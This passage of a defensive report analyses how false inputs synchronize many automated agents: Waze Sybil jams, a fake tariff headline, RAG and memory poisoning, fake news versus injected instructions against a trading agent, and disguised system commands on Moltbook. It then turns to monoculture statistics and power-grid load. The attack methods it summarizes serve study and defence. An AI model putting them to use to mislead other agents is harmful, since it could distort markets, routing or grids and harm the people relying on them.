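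Real cars made a false jam harder to create because Waze gave extra weight to the larger group of cars when it averaged reported speeds. By the formula that Wang and colleagues inferred from their tests, three real cars at 30 miles an hour and one fake car at 10 would give a published speed of 28.75, compared with a plain average of 25. With three fake cars and one real one, the published speed would be 11.25, compared with a plain average of 15. The weighting therefore reduces the effect of false reports until they become the majority, when it increases their effect. An attacker could feasibly create such a majority, since a single program could register 1,000 Sybil accounts in a day.

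Fake accidents on Waze also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later without any verification, but fake traffic jams did not. A defender counting the agents that read a feed therefore has to include those that read any service that copies it.

To avoid affecting real drivers, Wang and colleagues worked on empty roads, usually in the early hours, and stopped when a Waze user came near. They showed that one person could falsify the map and change the route Waze recommended, at least as Waze worked then. The experiments don't show how many drivers would have followed a false report on a busy road, or whether the detour would have jammed.

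Fake cars are never physically near a real phone, and an attacker can't change that by adding accounts. Wang and colleagues proposed that phones record when they have been near each other. Fake cars could join the network formed by these records only through the few real phones that the attacker owned, so they would form a cluster with few links to the rest. This pattern made them detectable in large simulations.

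### A public post that became news: April 2025

A public post can also reach a far larger audience when publishers repeat it. On 7 April 2025, during a volatile morning for US shares, a false claim spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. It named his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who had given a television interview about two hours earlier. The earliest post Euronews (2025) found came from an X account with about 800 followers.

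An anonymous account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, soon repeated the claim to more than 850,000 followers. The business channel CNBC mentioned it at around 10:14 a.m. while trying to explain why the market was moving, according to Market Index. A CNBC employee then put the report in an on-screen banner, wrongly believing that someone had confirmed it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. By 10:19, the news agency Reuters had sent an alert that cited CNBC, according to WTTW News' *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

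The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all the gain after the White House denied the claim, Fortune (2025) reported. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public (2025), which cited Dow Jones Market Data. CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact, but Reuters did not formally withdraw its alert until 12:28 p.m. An agent that read only the Reuters feed could have gone more than two hours without a retraction.

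Checking several sources would not have helped much. An agent could have found the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters and counted three sources, although CNBC had picked it up from X and Reuters had copied CNBC. The Walter Bloomberg post cited Reuters, so the citations were circular.

The evidence that algorithms played a role is weaker here than in 2013. Prices were already moving when CNBC first mentioned the claim, so some traders may have been acting on the posts alone. But an account with 850,000 followers reaches people as well as programs, and those people had several minutes to react. None of these reports separates automated trades from human ones. The market was also unsettled before the claim appeared, so the false headline may not account for the whole $2.4 trillion. The reports also don't establish whether the first post was a deliberate lie or a misreading of the interview.

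### Stores of text

Many language-model agents search a collection of saved documents before they answer or act, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some also keep notes between sessions. An attacker may be able to add a false document to the collection by editing a shared company wiki, or by publishing a web page that is automatically copied into it.

Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which a handful of carefully written documents in a large collection reliably changed the answers to chosen questions. In another experiment they cite, an attack on agents' stored memories succeeded more than 80% of the time. The attack left the agents' behaviour in other situations largely unaffected, so an owner who tested them with ordinary questions would probably not have noticed it.

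A false document tends to affect agents more slowly than a false price. Every charger receives a new price at about the same moment, but agents look up a document only when they need it. Their responses are therefore spread out, unless they all run the same search on a schedule, such as just before a market opens. However, a false document can mislead agents for months, while a price expires within the hour.

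The lasting copy does help an investigator. Franklin and colleagues describe a method that traces a poisoned answer back to the document that caused it. But deleting that document may not be enough if agents have already copied its claims into their own notes.

### False claims and injected instructions

Text from any of these entry points can contain a false claim, which leaves an agent's decision rule unchanged, or an injected instruction, which replaces that rule. A simple thermostat is vulnerable only to false claims, because it treats all input as a number.

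A filter that looks for commands can catch an injected instruction but not a false news report, which contains no command. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared both kinds of attack on an agent that trades shares. The agent received market data and news for one of 15 US stocks and chose to buy, sell or hold. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's choice of action or number of shares.

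False information succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for injected instructions. Wang and Saxena explain that the agent doesn't readily drop its trading goal when a piece of text tells it to, but reacting to news is part of that goal. Two false reports of about 30 words each changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run.

The agent responded more to how a report looked than to what it claimed. When Wang and Saxena removed a named source or a label such as "BREAKING", a report's success rate could fall from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same. Real news has the same marks of credibility, so an agent can't just ignore reports that have them. A larger model, GPT-4o, completely resisted some of the cruder manipulations, but invented facts still changed its decisions 93% of the time.

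Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for a whole market. It counted any change to a decision as a success, including a different number of shares, so a 62% success rate doesn't mean that 62% of agents would sell. The result also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would otherwise have bought. Agents about to make different decisions would therefore respond less uniformly than the overall success rates suggest.

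Agents already encounter plenty of hostile text outside the laboratory. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents, usually set up by people, post and reply to each other. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 228,684 Moltbook posts made between 28 January and 13 February 2026, mostly with a language model, and labelled 18.28% of them harmful.

That figure combines very different kinds of posts. Most of the harmful posts were in a "manipulative" category, which covered emotional pressure and false authority. 10a Labs warned that this category may have included too many posts. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of the total, were malicious in the narrower sense of containing scams, attempts to steal passwords or instructions to run harmful software. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts that the model classified as malicious. The largest cluster, about 6% of the malicious posts,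 promoted a fraudulent automated trading signal and came from just two accounts.

A few accounts could also flood the network. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator produced 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. One of their two campaigns included text disguised as system commands telling agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. Moltbook did not yet require the test meant to keep out automated human posting, though people could later get round the test too.

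These numbers describe what agents could have read. 10a Labs did not try to measure whether any agent obeyed, so the study provides no evidence that agents acted on the posts together. It is also unclear how many accounts were autonomous agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of Moltbook activity and found that social engineering, meaning persuasion and deception, made up 31.9% of attempted attacks, and injected instructions 3.7%, whether or not they succeeded. Hostile posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones, but a reply or an upvote doesn't show that an agent acted on the post.

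An input can also mislead an agent without containing a false claim or an instruction. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which language-model pricing agents changed their behaviour when only the number format, the order of competitors or the accompanying commentary changed. All the prices were correct, so a check on the values would have found no errors.

### How a false input spreads through a population

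Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "systemic traps" for inputs meant to cause large failures through the combined behaviour of many agents. They list five kinds. Two of them, the use of shared signals to keep prices high and the use of Sybil identities, have already come up. A third splits a harmful instruction into harmless-looking fragments that become dangerous when cooperating agents combine them. In the other two, congestion traps and interdependence cascades, a false value in a feed could make a shared system fail.

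In a congestion trap, a signal sends many similar agents to the same limited resource at the same time, as the false traffic report did with the 900 vans. The resource can also be a server. Franklin and colleagues suggest that a source of information that appears valuable could attract so many data-gathering agents that they overload the server that holds it. An attacker would only have to advertise the source to cause this.

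An interdependence cascade works in sequence, like the chain of sales that began with a false headline and continued through the falling price. Suppose 100 agents sell shares because of the headline, and each sale leads to an average of R further sales. The total number of sales is then

100 × (1 + R + R² + …) = 100 / (1 − R)

as long as R is less than 1. If R is 0.5, the total is 200. If R is 0.9, it is 1,000. If R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the selling continues until the agents run out of shares or something else stops it, such as an exchange that halts trading. A small rise in how strongly agents react to each other can thus turn a minor disturbance into a collapse. Franklin and colleagues expect populations of agents to behave in this way, absorbing small shocks but failing quickly beyond some threshold, as financial networks do.

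The number of agents reading the false feed sets an upper limit on how many respond in a congestion trap, but not in a cascade, where agents that never read the feed join in later.

A cascade can even happen inside one firm. Sua, Dong and colleagues (*Contagion on the Trading Floor*, 2026) studied trading systems in which one language-model agent analyses the news and passes its view to others. They planted false but plausible social-media posts in the analyst's input and tracked how far beliefs shifted at each later stage. Some ways of arranging and instructing the agents reduced the effect, so a false post that reaches the first agent need not determine the trade.

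Franklin and colleagues call this class of attack more theoretical than others and describe the evidence so far as preliminary. They expect it to emerge "as agent economies achieve scale". In one experiment they cite, a hostile image placed in a single agent's memory spread as agents interacted in pairs, until almost the whole population was misbehaving. But the image took control of the agents it reached, so the experiment involved compromised agents rather than sound ones reading a false feed.

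## Measuring how alike the agents respond

In the van example, 90% of the planners that read the false report chose road A. For a real fleet, a defender has to measure this follow-through rate. The rate describes the response to a single message, while the response correlation, ρ, describes how closely the agents' actions move together over many messages. It is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always do the same thing.

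Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They showed that a scoring rule can seem best to everyone who adopts it and still leave society worse off, because all its users make the same mistakes.

### The agreement test

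A defender can measure agreement in four steps:

1. Give the same input to many agents, running separately so that none can see what the others do, and record each agent's action.
2. Repeat this with many different inputs. Calculate how often each agent acts, and how often two agents do the same thing.
3. Compare that agreement with what independent choices at the same average rates would give.
4. Change one thing at a time: the value in the feed, the model or controller, and the wording of the prompt.

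If two agents act at average rates p₁ and p₂, independent choices would match with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where the first term is the chance that both act and the second is the chance that neither does. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, use this baseline to judge how often one model repeats its own answer to the same input, and how often two different models give the same answer.

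When both agents have the same rate p, the baseline also gives ρ. Correlation adds ρp(1 − p) to the chance that both act, and the same amount to the chance that neither does. If A is the observed agreement and A₀ the baseline, then A = A₀ + 2ρp(1 − p). Since 2p(1 − p) equals 1 − A₀,

ρ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Two chargers might each start on half of the price messages they receive and do the same thing 80% of the time. The baseline, which is the agreement expected by chance, is 50%, so ρ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each started on only 10% of messages, the baseline would be 82%, and 80% agreement would be slightly less than chance. The defender therefore needs to know the average start rates to interpret high agreement.

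The second step matters because a defender can't detect a correlation from a single input. If the defender sends one price, 3 cents, and every charger starts, the average rate and the baseline are both 100%. The defender then knows the follow-through rate for that price, but not whether the chargers share one rule or have a thousand different rules that happen to give the same result.

The inputs should also include values well outside the normal range. For example, if 1,000 chargers have price thresholds spread evenly between 5 and 25 cents, a price of 15 cents starts half of them, and small changes around that price start or stop only a few. A price of 3 cents starts all 1,000. A defender who tried only prices near 15 cents might wrongly conclude that the varied thresholds prevent the chargers from all starting at once.

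If the agents are built on language models, the defender should also send each prompt to the same model more than once, because the output is partly random. If the model often gives conflicting answers to the same prompt, two copies of it will often give conflicting answers too.

### Why a larger population doesn't smooth out the swings

When agents choose independently, their differences mostly cancel in a large population. Even a small correlation limits how far this goes. Let Xᵢ be the action of agent i, such as the power it draws, and let every agent's action have variance σ² and every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of N actions consists of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

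Var(X̄) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the population grows. The second term, ρσ², doesn't depend on N at all.

With N = 1,000 and σ = 1, the variance is 0.001 when ρ = 0, and the standard deviation is about 0.03. When ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.0008 + 0.2, and the standard deviation is about 0.45. Adding agents barely changes this second standard deviation.

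| Number of agents | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

For 1,000 chargers that each start on half of all messages, σ is 0.5. The number that start on a given message averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the chargers respond independently and about 224 if ρ = 0.2.

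Another way to express the same result is to ask how many independent agents would produce swings of the same size. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the answer for yes-or-no choices from the variance formula:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, 1,000 agents are equivalent to about five independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that equivalent number above 1/ρ, which is five.

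*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit in a simulated betting market. Copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between their errors was about 0.7, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. This effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, and the market was never more accurate than a single agent. The questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have increased the correlation.

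Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In their cleanest comparison, a model's error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this stage. A larger version's rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and that model also became more accurate. The same training can therefore make a model more useful to each of its owners and make its copies more alike.

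ρ alone doesn't determine the largest swing a population could make. Two groups of 1,000 chargers could both have ρ = 0.2 and an average rate of one half. In one group, every message starts either about 720 chargers or about 280. In the other, the chargers choose independently on four messages out of five, and the remaining one starts all of them or none. An attacker who found the right message could move the whole second group. A defender should therefore keep the full record of responses and look closely at the most extreme ones.

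### Four agents and a shared identifier

Agents can agree because of an irrelevant part of their input. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave groups of four agents a task inspired by the El Farol bar problem. Without communicating, each agent chose whether to take part. The group's loss was (s − q)², where s is the share that took part and q is the target share, set at 1/3 for the group experiment.

The prompt had no instruction to choose randomly, but it didn't assign roles either, so the agents had no agreed way to send exactly one of the four. Ezaki and colleagues therefore compared each group with four independent agents that each take part with probability 1/3. The expected loss of such a group is the variance of the share taking part, (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or about 0.056. All four agents make the same choice with probability (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴, or about 21%.

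Some prompts also contained an identifier, a long random code like those software uses to label records. In tests of single agents, several reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, behaved as though they had converted the code to a number and compared it with the target. At a target of 1/3, they took part if the number was in the lowest third of the possible range. When one of these models received the same identifier twice, it gave the same answer 78% to 92% of the time, whereas independent choices would have matched about half the time.

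Ezaki and colleagues then ran 64 groups for each model and condition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the rule most closely. Where the table gives two figures, GPT-6 Sol's comes first.

| What the four agents received | Average loss | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A different random identifier or random number each | 0.041 to 0.051 | Close to independent choice |
| One shared identifier | 0.21 and 0.19 | 91% and 88% of groups unanimous, against 19% and 22% expected |
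| Different identifiers created in the same millisecond | 0.385 and 0.368 | 95% and 93% of agents took part |

Sharing one identifier left the average rate of participation almost unchanged. A test of a single agent with many identifiers would have found a rate close to the target. The loss came from correlation between the agents, and the variance formula accounts for the size of the loss. If ρ were 1, the four agents would always make the same choice, and the loss would be 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22.

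The identifiers created in the same millisecond failed for another reason. Each agent had its own identifier, but the identifiers begin with the time of creation, so all four had the same leading digits. In 2026 those digits put the number in the lowest third, so nearly every agent took part and even the average rate was wrong.

Two further conditions show the limits of the rule. When the agents had no identifier, Gemini 3.8 Flash never took part, which gives a loss of 0.111. GPT-6 Sol's groups in this condition were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from its participation rate, so identical prompts alone did not make its copies act together. When the agents were numbered 1 to 4, the rule predicted that nearly all of them would take part, but GPT-6 Sol's agents took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, depending on their number.

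The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a later run, sharing an identifier under its original name, "agent_id", raised the loss by 0.17 for both models. Renaming it "record_id" roughly halved the increase for GPT-6 Sol. The increase almost disappeared for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but mainly because that model largely stopped taking part. Ezaki and colleagues also told each agent to choose with probability 1/3, "at random and independently of the other agents". With a shared identifier, 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18% and 40%.

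For a defender, the most useful result may be that tests of single agents predicted the behaviour of groups. Ezaki and colleagues fixed their predictions before running the groups, and those for shared and time-ordered identifiers came close to the observed losses. Testing one agent many times takes far fewer resources than assembling a population. But the predictions failed for numbered agents, so the test inputs have to resemble the ones the agents will receive.

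Each study was run only once, the groups had only four members, and the agents made one-off decisions without tools or memory. The experiment contained no false data. The effect was much weaker in a third model, GPT-6 Luna, where 33% of the shared-identifier groups were unanimous. The experiment shows that a message sent to every agent can coordinate them through its label as well as its content, so a defender should vary both.

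### A simulated market with true and false signals

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had good reason to respond alike. The agents traded a share whose true value the researchers controlled. If the share is worth $120 and sells for $100, every competent agent should buy, and their agreement helps by moving the price towards the true value.

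Ross and colleagues therefore separated each trade into a corrective part, proportional to the gap between the true value and the price, and a remainder they call non-corrective, which includes reactions to a recent trend or to an analyst's opinion. In a large population, the remainders cancel if they are independent, but if they are correlated they leave the floor ρσ² from the variance formula, where σ² is now the variance of the remainder.

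To measure this correlation, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios, which differed in the price gap, recent price movement, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario and fitted a straight line relating the model's trades to the gap. They then correlated the remainders, meaning the part of the trades that the line did not explain, for all 21 pairs of models. The variance of the average remainder could not fall below about 0.010, roughly half the single-model variance of 0.021, which corresponds to a ρ of nearly 0.5.

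Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Capability and a shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with the MMLU-Pro scores, and 47.5% with the Chatbot Arena ratings. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

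This is suggestive, but the sample is small. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so the 21 correlations aren't independent, and one unusual model could affect many of them. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness in individual trades, which would probably be less alike. The fitted line accounts only for the price gap, so the remainder includes any sensible reaction to the price trend.

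The market simulations lasted 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after another third. The traders were copies of one language model mixed with noise traders, which buy and sell at random. A market maker stood ready to trade with all of them. After each round, the price moved in proportion to shares bought minus shares sold.

Ross and colleagues ran five simulations per condition with each of three language models. When the signal of the share's value was accurate, the tracking error (the average distance between price and true value) fell steadily as the models replaced noise traders. When the models did all the trading, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more heavily on a given gap had lower tracking errors, but three models are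 too few to establish a general relationship.

In the next experiment, every agent also read eight comments each round. In the neutral version, these were ordinary market remarks that pointed in different directions, and the models still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. In the false version, all eight said that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high, and the tracking error rose steeply with the models' share of the market. When models made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders.

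With neutral commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but three models are too few to establish that capability made it more vulnerable.

The factor of five to seven is a poor guide to real markets for several reasons. Ross and colleagues ran only three simulations per condition. The market had one share, and the other traders acted at random, so none of them would notice that the share was cheap and buy it. The commentary also combined a false claim with an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the result doesn't show how much harm the claim would have done by itself.

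The experiment also lacked a condition in which each agent read different false comments, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the agents being wrong together and how much from each of them being badly wrong. Ross and colleagues did not test how the error changes with the number of agents either, so the floor remains a prediction for their market. The simulations do show that agents that stabilize a market when their common information is true can destabilize it when that information is false, so a test that uses only accurate data would miss the danger.

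### Whether mixing models helps

Using several models instead of one usually makes agents' responses less alike, but how much depends on the task. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to respond to open-ended prompts such as "name a city". Some only had to give a valid answer, others had to match an unseen partner's answer, and the rest had to differ from their partner's. The table shows how often two respondents gave the same answer.

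| Task | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first row primary monoculture, because nothing rewards it. They call the changes in the other rows strategic monoculture, in which agents adjust how alike they are to suit the incentives. The last task is the most like the vans' situation, since the vans do best when they spread out. Pairing different models cut agreement in that task by two thirds. Agreement also varied widely between models. When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time, and copies of Gemma3-27B did so 93% of the time.

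Pairs of models that agreed more when nothing was at stake also tended to agree more when told to differ, so a defender can learn something from a simple test without incentives. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement in all three tasks, but the models were still worse than people at giving different answers. Giving different answers is easier when naming a city, because there are thousands to choose from. When there are only two roads, even two agents choosing at random will pick the same one half the time.

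Agreement between different models is much higher when they answer factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The link with accuracy fits what Ross and colleagues found, but the effect of a common company does not. With only 21 pairs, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

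A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows that using a mix of models can still leave decisions far from independent. Twenty firms with the same job description each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each firm uses a randomly chosen model, around 20% get none. If the firms chose applicants independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get none. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job rather than rejected in error.

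Other studies find similarly small gains in independence:

- Begin and colleagues found that the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. For ten agents, that raises the effective number from 1.4 to 2.2.
- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five different models classify software and calculated that their answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones.
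- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

Besides mixing models, a population can be varied by giving copies of one model different roles. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies roles such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy.

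All these figures depend on what the analyst treats as independent behaviour. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models will agree more than their average accuracy predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When they adjusted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement in earlier work shrank, and some became slightly negative.

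But the method estimated a question's difficulty only from how many models got it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, it attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions, and the excess agreement vanished. The excess returned as they added models from other companies. A set of very similar models can therefore make monoculture harder to detect. In a larger and more varied collection, models still formed clusters that matched their origins, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture. They advise analysts to justify their baseline in advance and check whether the result holds under other reasonable ones.

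A defender can choose the baseline to suit the decision. Estimating load requires the raw agreement, because a transformer will overload whether 1,000 chargers have the same flaw or all respond sensibly to the same low price. The cause of the agreement matters when deciding whether to add a second model, since a new model won't remove agreement that comes from the input itself.

Ross and colleagues make this distinction precise by dividing the variance of the remainder into three parts. One is common to all agents of the same model family, one is common to every agent because of their surroundings, and one is unique to each agent. Suppose these make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. In a large population split equally between k families, the average correlation is

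0.2 + 0.3/k

With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average action is about 0.71 with one family, 0.59 with two and 0.48 with ten. It can't fall below 0.45, however many families there are. Mixing families doesn't reduce the part that comes from the agents' surroundings, and a false feed that every agent reads adds to that part.

Agents can also become more or less alike once they affect each other. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which six agents repeatedly predicted the price of an asset, and higher predictions raised the price. With the same set-up, markets with a mixture of models sometimes settled at the asset's underlying value and sometimes formed repeated bubbles. Some advanced models that valued the asset correctly alongside models of the same kind began to follow the trend when other agents did. A correlation measured on isolated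 agents could therefore be lower than the correlation when they interact.

However, there is some evidence that agents from a single model family can take opposing actions if they have different goals and holdings. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes such agents trading real money while reading the same market data. Their users had given them different strategies, and they held different assets. They rushed towards the same tokens, but 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token concerned. The figure doesn't show that the two sides were balanced, since a period with 99 purchases and one sale would count too.

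None of these studies gave the same false feed to a mixed population and to a uniform one and compared their combined actions. Ross and colleagues used one model family in each simulated market. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models, given the same identifiers, made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected from independent choices, but did not test groups that combined these models. The work on factual errors covers many more models, but a wrong answer to an exam question is only a rough proxy for a purchase or a charging decision. Johnson's experiment, in which mixed populations sometimes overloaded a resource more often than agents choosing by independent coin flips, used accurate information. These results also provide no evidence about simple controllers from different manufacturers, whose rules may differ more than language models do,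 or may all contain the same standard threshold.

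## Estimating the combined load and what a power grid can absorb

A grid operator needs to know how many megawatts a synchronized response would add or remove, and how quickly. This depends on the follow-through rate and the correlation ρ, as well as how many devices there are, how much power each draws, and how many are already running when the signal arrives.

### Why grids count on customers not acting at once

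Suppose 100 homes on a street each have a 7 kW car charger. Together they could draw 700 kW, but the utility doesn't build the street's transformer for that load, because most cars are away or full at any given moment. If ten chargers are usually running, they draw 70 kW. The share of devices running at the same moment is the coincidence factor, which is 10% here.

The coincidence factor is predictable as long as the chargers run independently, because their differences mostly cancel. On the street, 10 chargers run at once, give or take 3 (one standard deviation). Among a million chargers, 100,000 run at once, give or take 300, so the combined load stays within a few megawatts of 700 MW. Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) describe the same smoothing for whole households in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*.

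Chargers that respond to the same price no longer draw power independently. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two chargers, the standard deviation of the million chargers' combined load would rise from 2 MW to 940 MW, while the average stayed at 700 MW.

### When a true price is enough

Several simulations have produced this kind of synchronization with accurate prices and no attacker. Han and colleagues gave each simulated household a battery and a controller that read an hourly price. The controller charged the battery at the full rate whenever the price was below a threshold that rose as the battery emptied. In one example, the threshold rose from 20 cents a kilowatt-hour for a full battery to 40 cents for an empty one.

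Without batteries, the households' combined demand never exceeded twice its average. With batteries, it was often close to one of two extremes, where either hardly any households were buying electricity or nearly all were charging at once. Each household used 0.5 kW on average and could charge at a further 2 kW, so at the upper extreme they drew five times their average.

Many of the peaks came when the price dropped after a long expensive spell, even if electricity was cheaper at other times. By then the batteries were empty, so the controllers would buy at a fairly high price. Electricity may still be scarce then, so demand response can create a peak when the grid would struggle to supply it. Larger batteries eventually made extreme peaks rarer but higher.

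The households used electricity differently but had identical batteries and control settings, which probably exaggerates the synchronization. The prices were artificial, with the same average and spread as German market prices, and they didn't respond to demand. If the price had risen as the batteries began charging, some controllers would have stopped charging.

Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, used a simpler model with a million agents. Each agent bought one unit of electricity when the price fell to or below its personal limit. The limit dropped after a purchase, since the agent's need was met, and occasionally rose again while the agent waited. On average, 979 agents bought at any one time, but at low prices the number could be more than a hundred times as high.

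That ratio is less alarming than it sounds. It is large because each agent bought so rarely, and a hundred times 979 is only about 10% of the agents. Krause and colleagues also left out all electricity use that can't be moved to another time. If flexible use made up 1% of a grid's average demand, a hundredfold peak in it would roughly double the total. The prices again followed a preset series that didn't respond to demand, although the peaks appeared with several kinds of series.

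In a third model, the price did react to demand. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid for electricity every five minutes and offered a higher price as their rooms got warmer. The local power line could carry 70% of the air conditioners' maximum load. If demand at the starting price exceeded that limit, the market raised the price until demand fit within it.

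The starting price was $42 a megawatt-hour for the first six hours, $20 for the next six, and $9 after that. At $42, few air conditioners ran, and within a few hours the rooms had warmed to similar temperatures. At $20, most air conditioners bid to run, and the market held demand at the line's limit. At $9, demand swung widely and repeatedly hit the limit. As one group of rooms cooled, its bids fell and its air conditioners stopped, while other rooms warmed up and their air conditioners started.

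Setting the thermostats to different temperatures did not prevent the swings, because the bids depended on how far each room was from its own target, and the long period of high prices had made those distances similar. Correlation can therefore change with recent prices. A defender who tests air conditioners on an ordinary afternoon could find a low ρ, but the same machines could have a much higher one after six hours of high prices. The simulation ignored the layout of the network and used sharper price steps than many customers would normally see.

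Synchronization can also undermine the forecasts used to set prices. In many European markets, the price for each hour is set a day ahead from forecast demand. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) modelled flexible customers who saw these prices and moved their use to cheaper hours. This made the forecasts wrong, and utilities had to correct the difference in the balancing market, where electricity usually costs more. A small number of flexible customers could reduce total costs, but a large number raised them. The model represented each customer's daily use as a simple wave that could move earlier or later, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

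A utility can use these models to begin an estimate without sending anyone a false signal. It can search its own records for the largest changes in load that followed genuine price changes. This estimate will be too low if a false price could be far outside the range that customers have seen.

### One million chargers on an invented grid

Imagine a grid with one million 7 kW chargers, 10% of which are normally running. A false low price arrives, and within seconds 60% are running. If N is the number of chargers, P the power each one draws, and c₀ and c₁ the coincidence factors before and after the signal, the change in load is

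ΔP = N × P × (c₁ − c₀)

The chargers' load rises by 3.5 GW, from 0.7 GW to 4.2 GW. The grid has 1.5 GW of reserve power available within seconds, so it is 2 GW short.

By the same formula, it takes about 214,000 more chargers running at once to use up the reserve (1.5 GW divided by 7 kW), so the grid reaches its limit when the coincidence factor rises from 10% to about 31%. The outcome also depends on what the chargers were doing before the signal, as the table shows. The table assumes that the grid can absorb a sudden drop of 1.5 GW as well as a sudden rise.

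| Running before | Running after | Change in load | Beyond the reserve by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | +3.5 GW | 2.0 GW |
| 10% | 30% | +1.4 GW | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | +1.4 GW | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | −0.7 GW | 0 |
| 60% | 0% | −4.2 GW | 2.7 GW |

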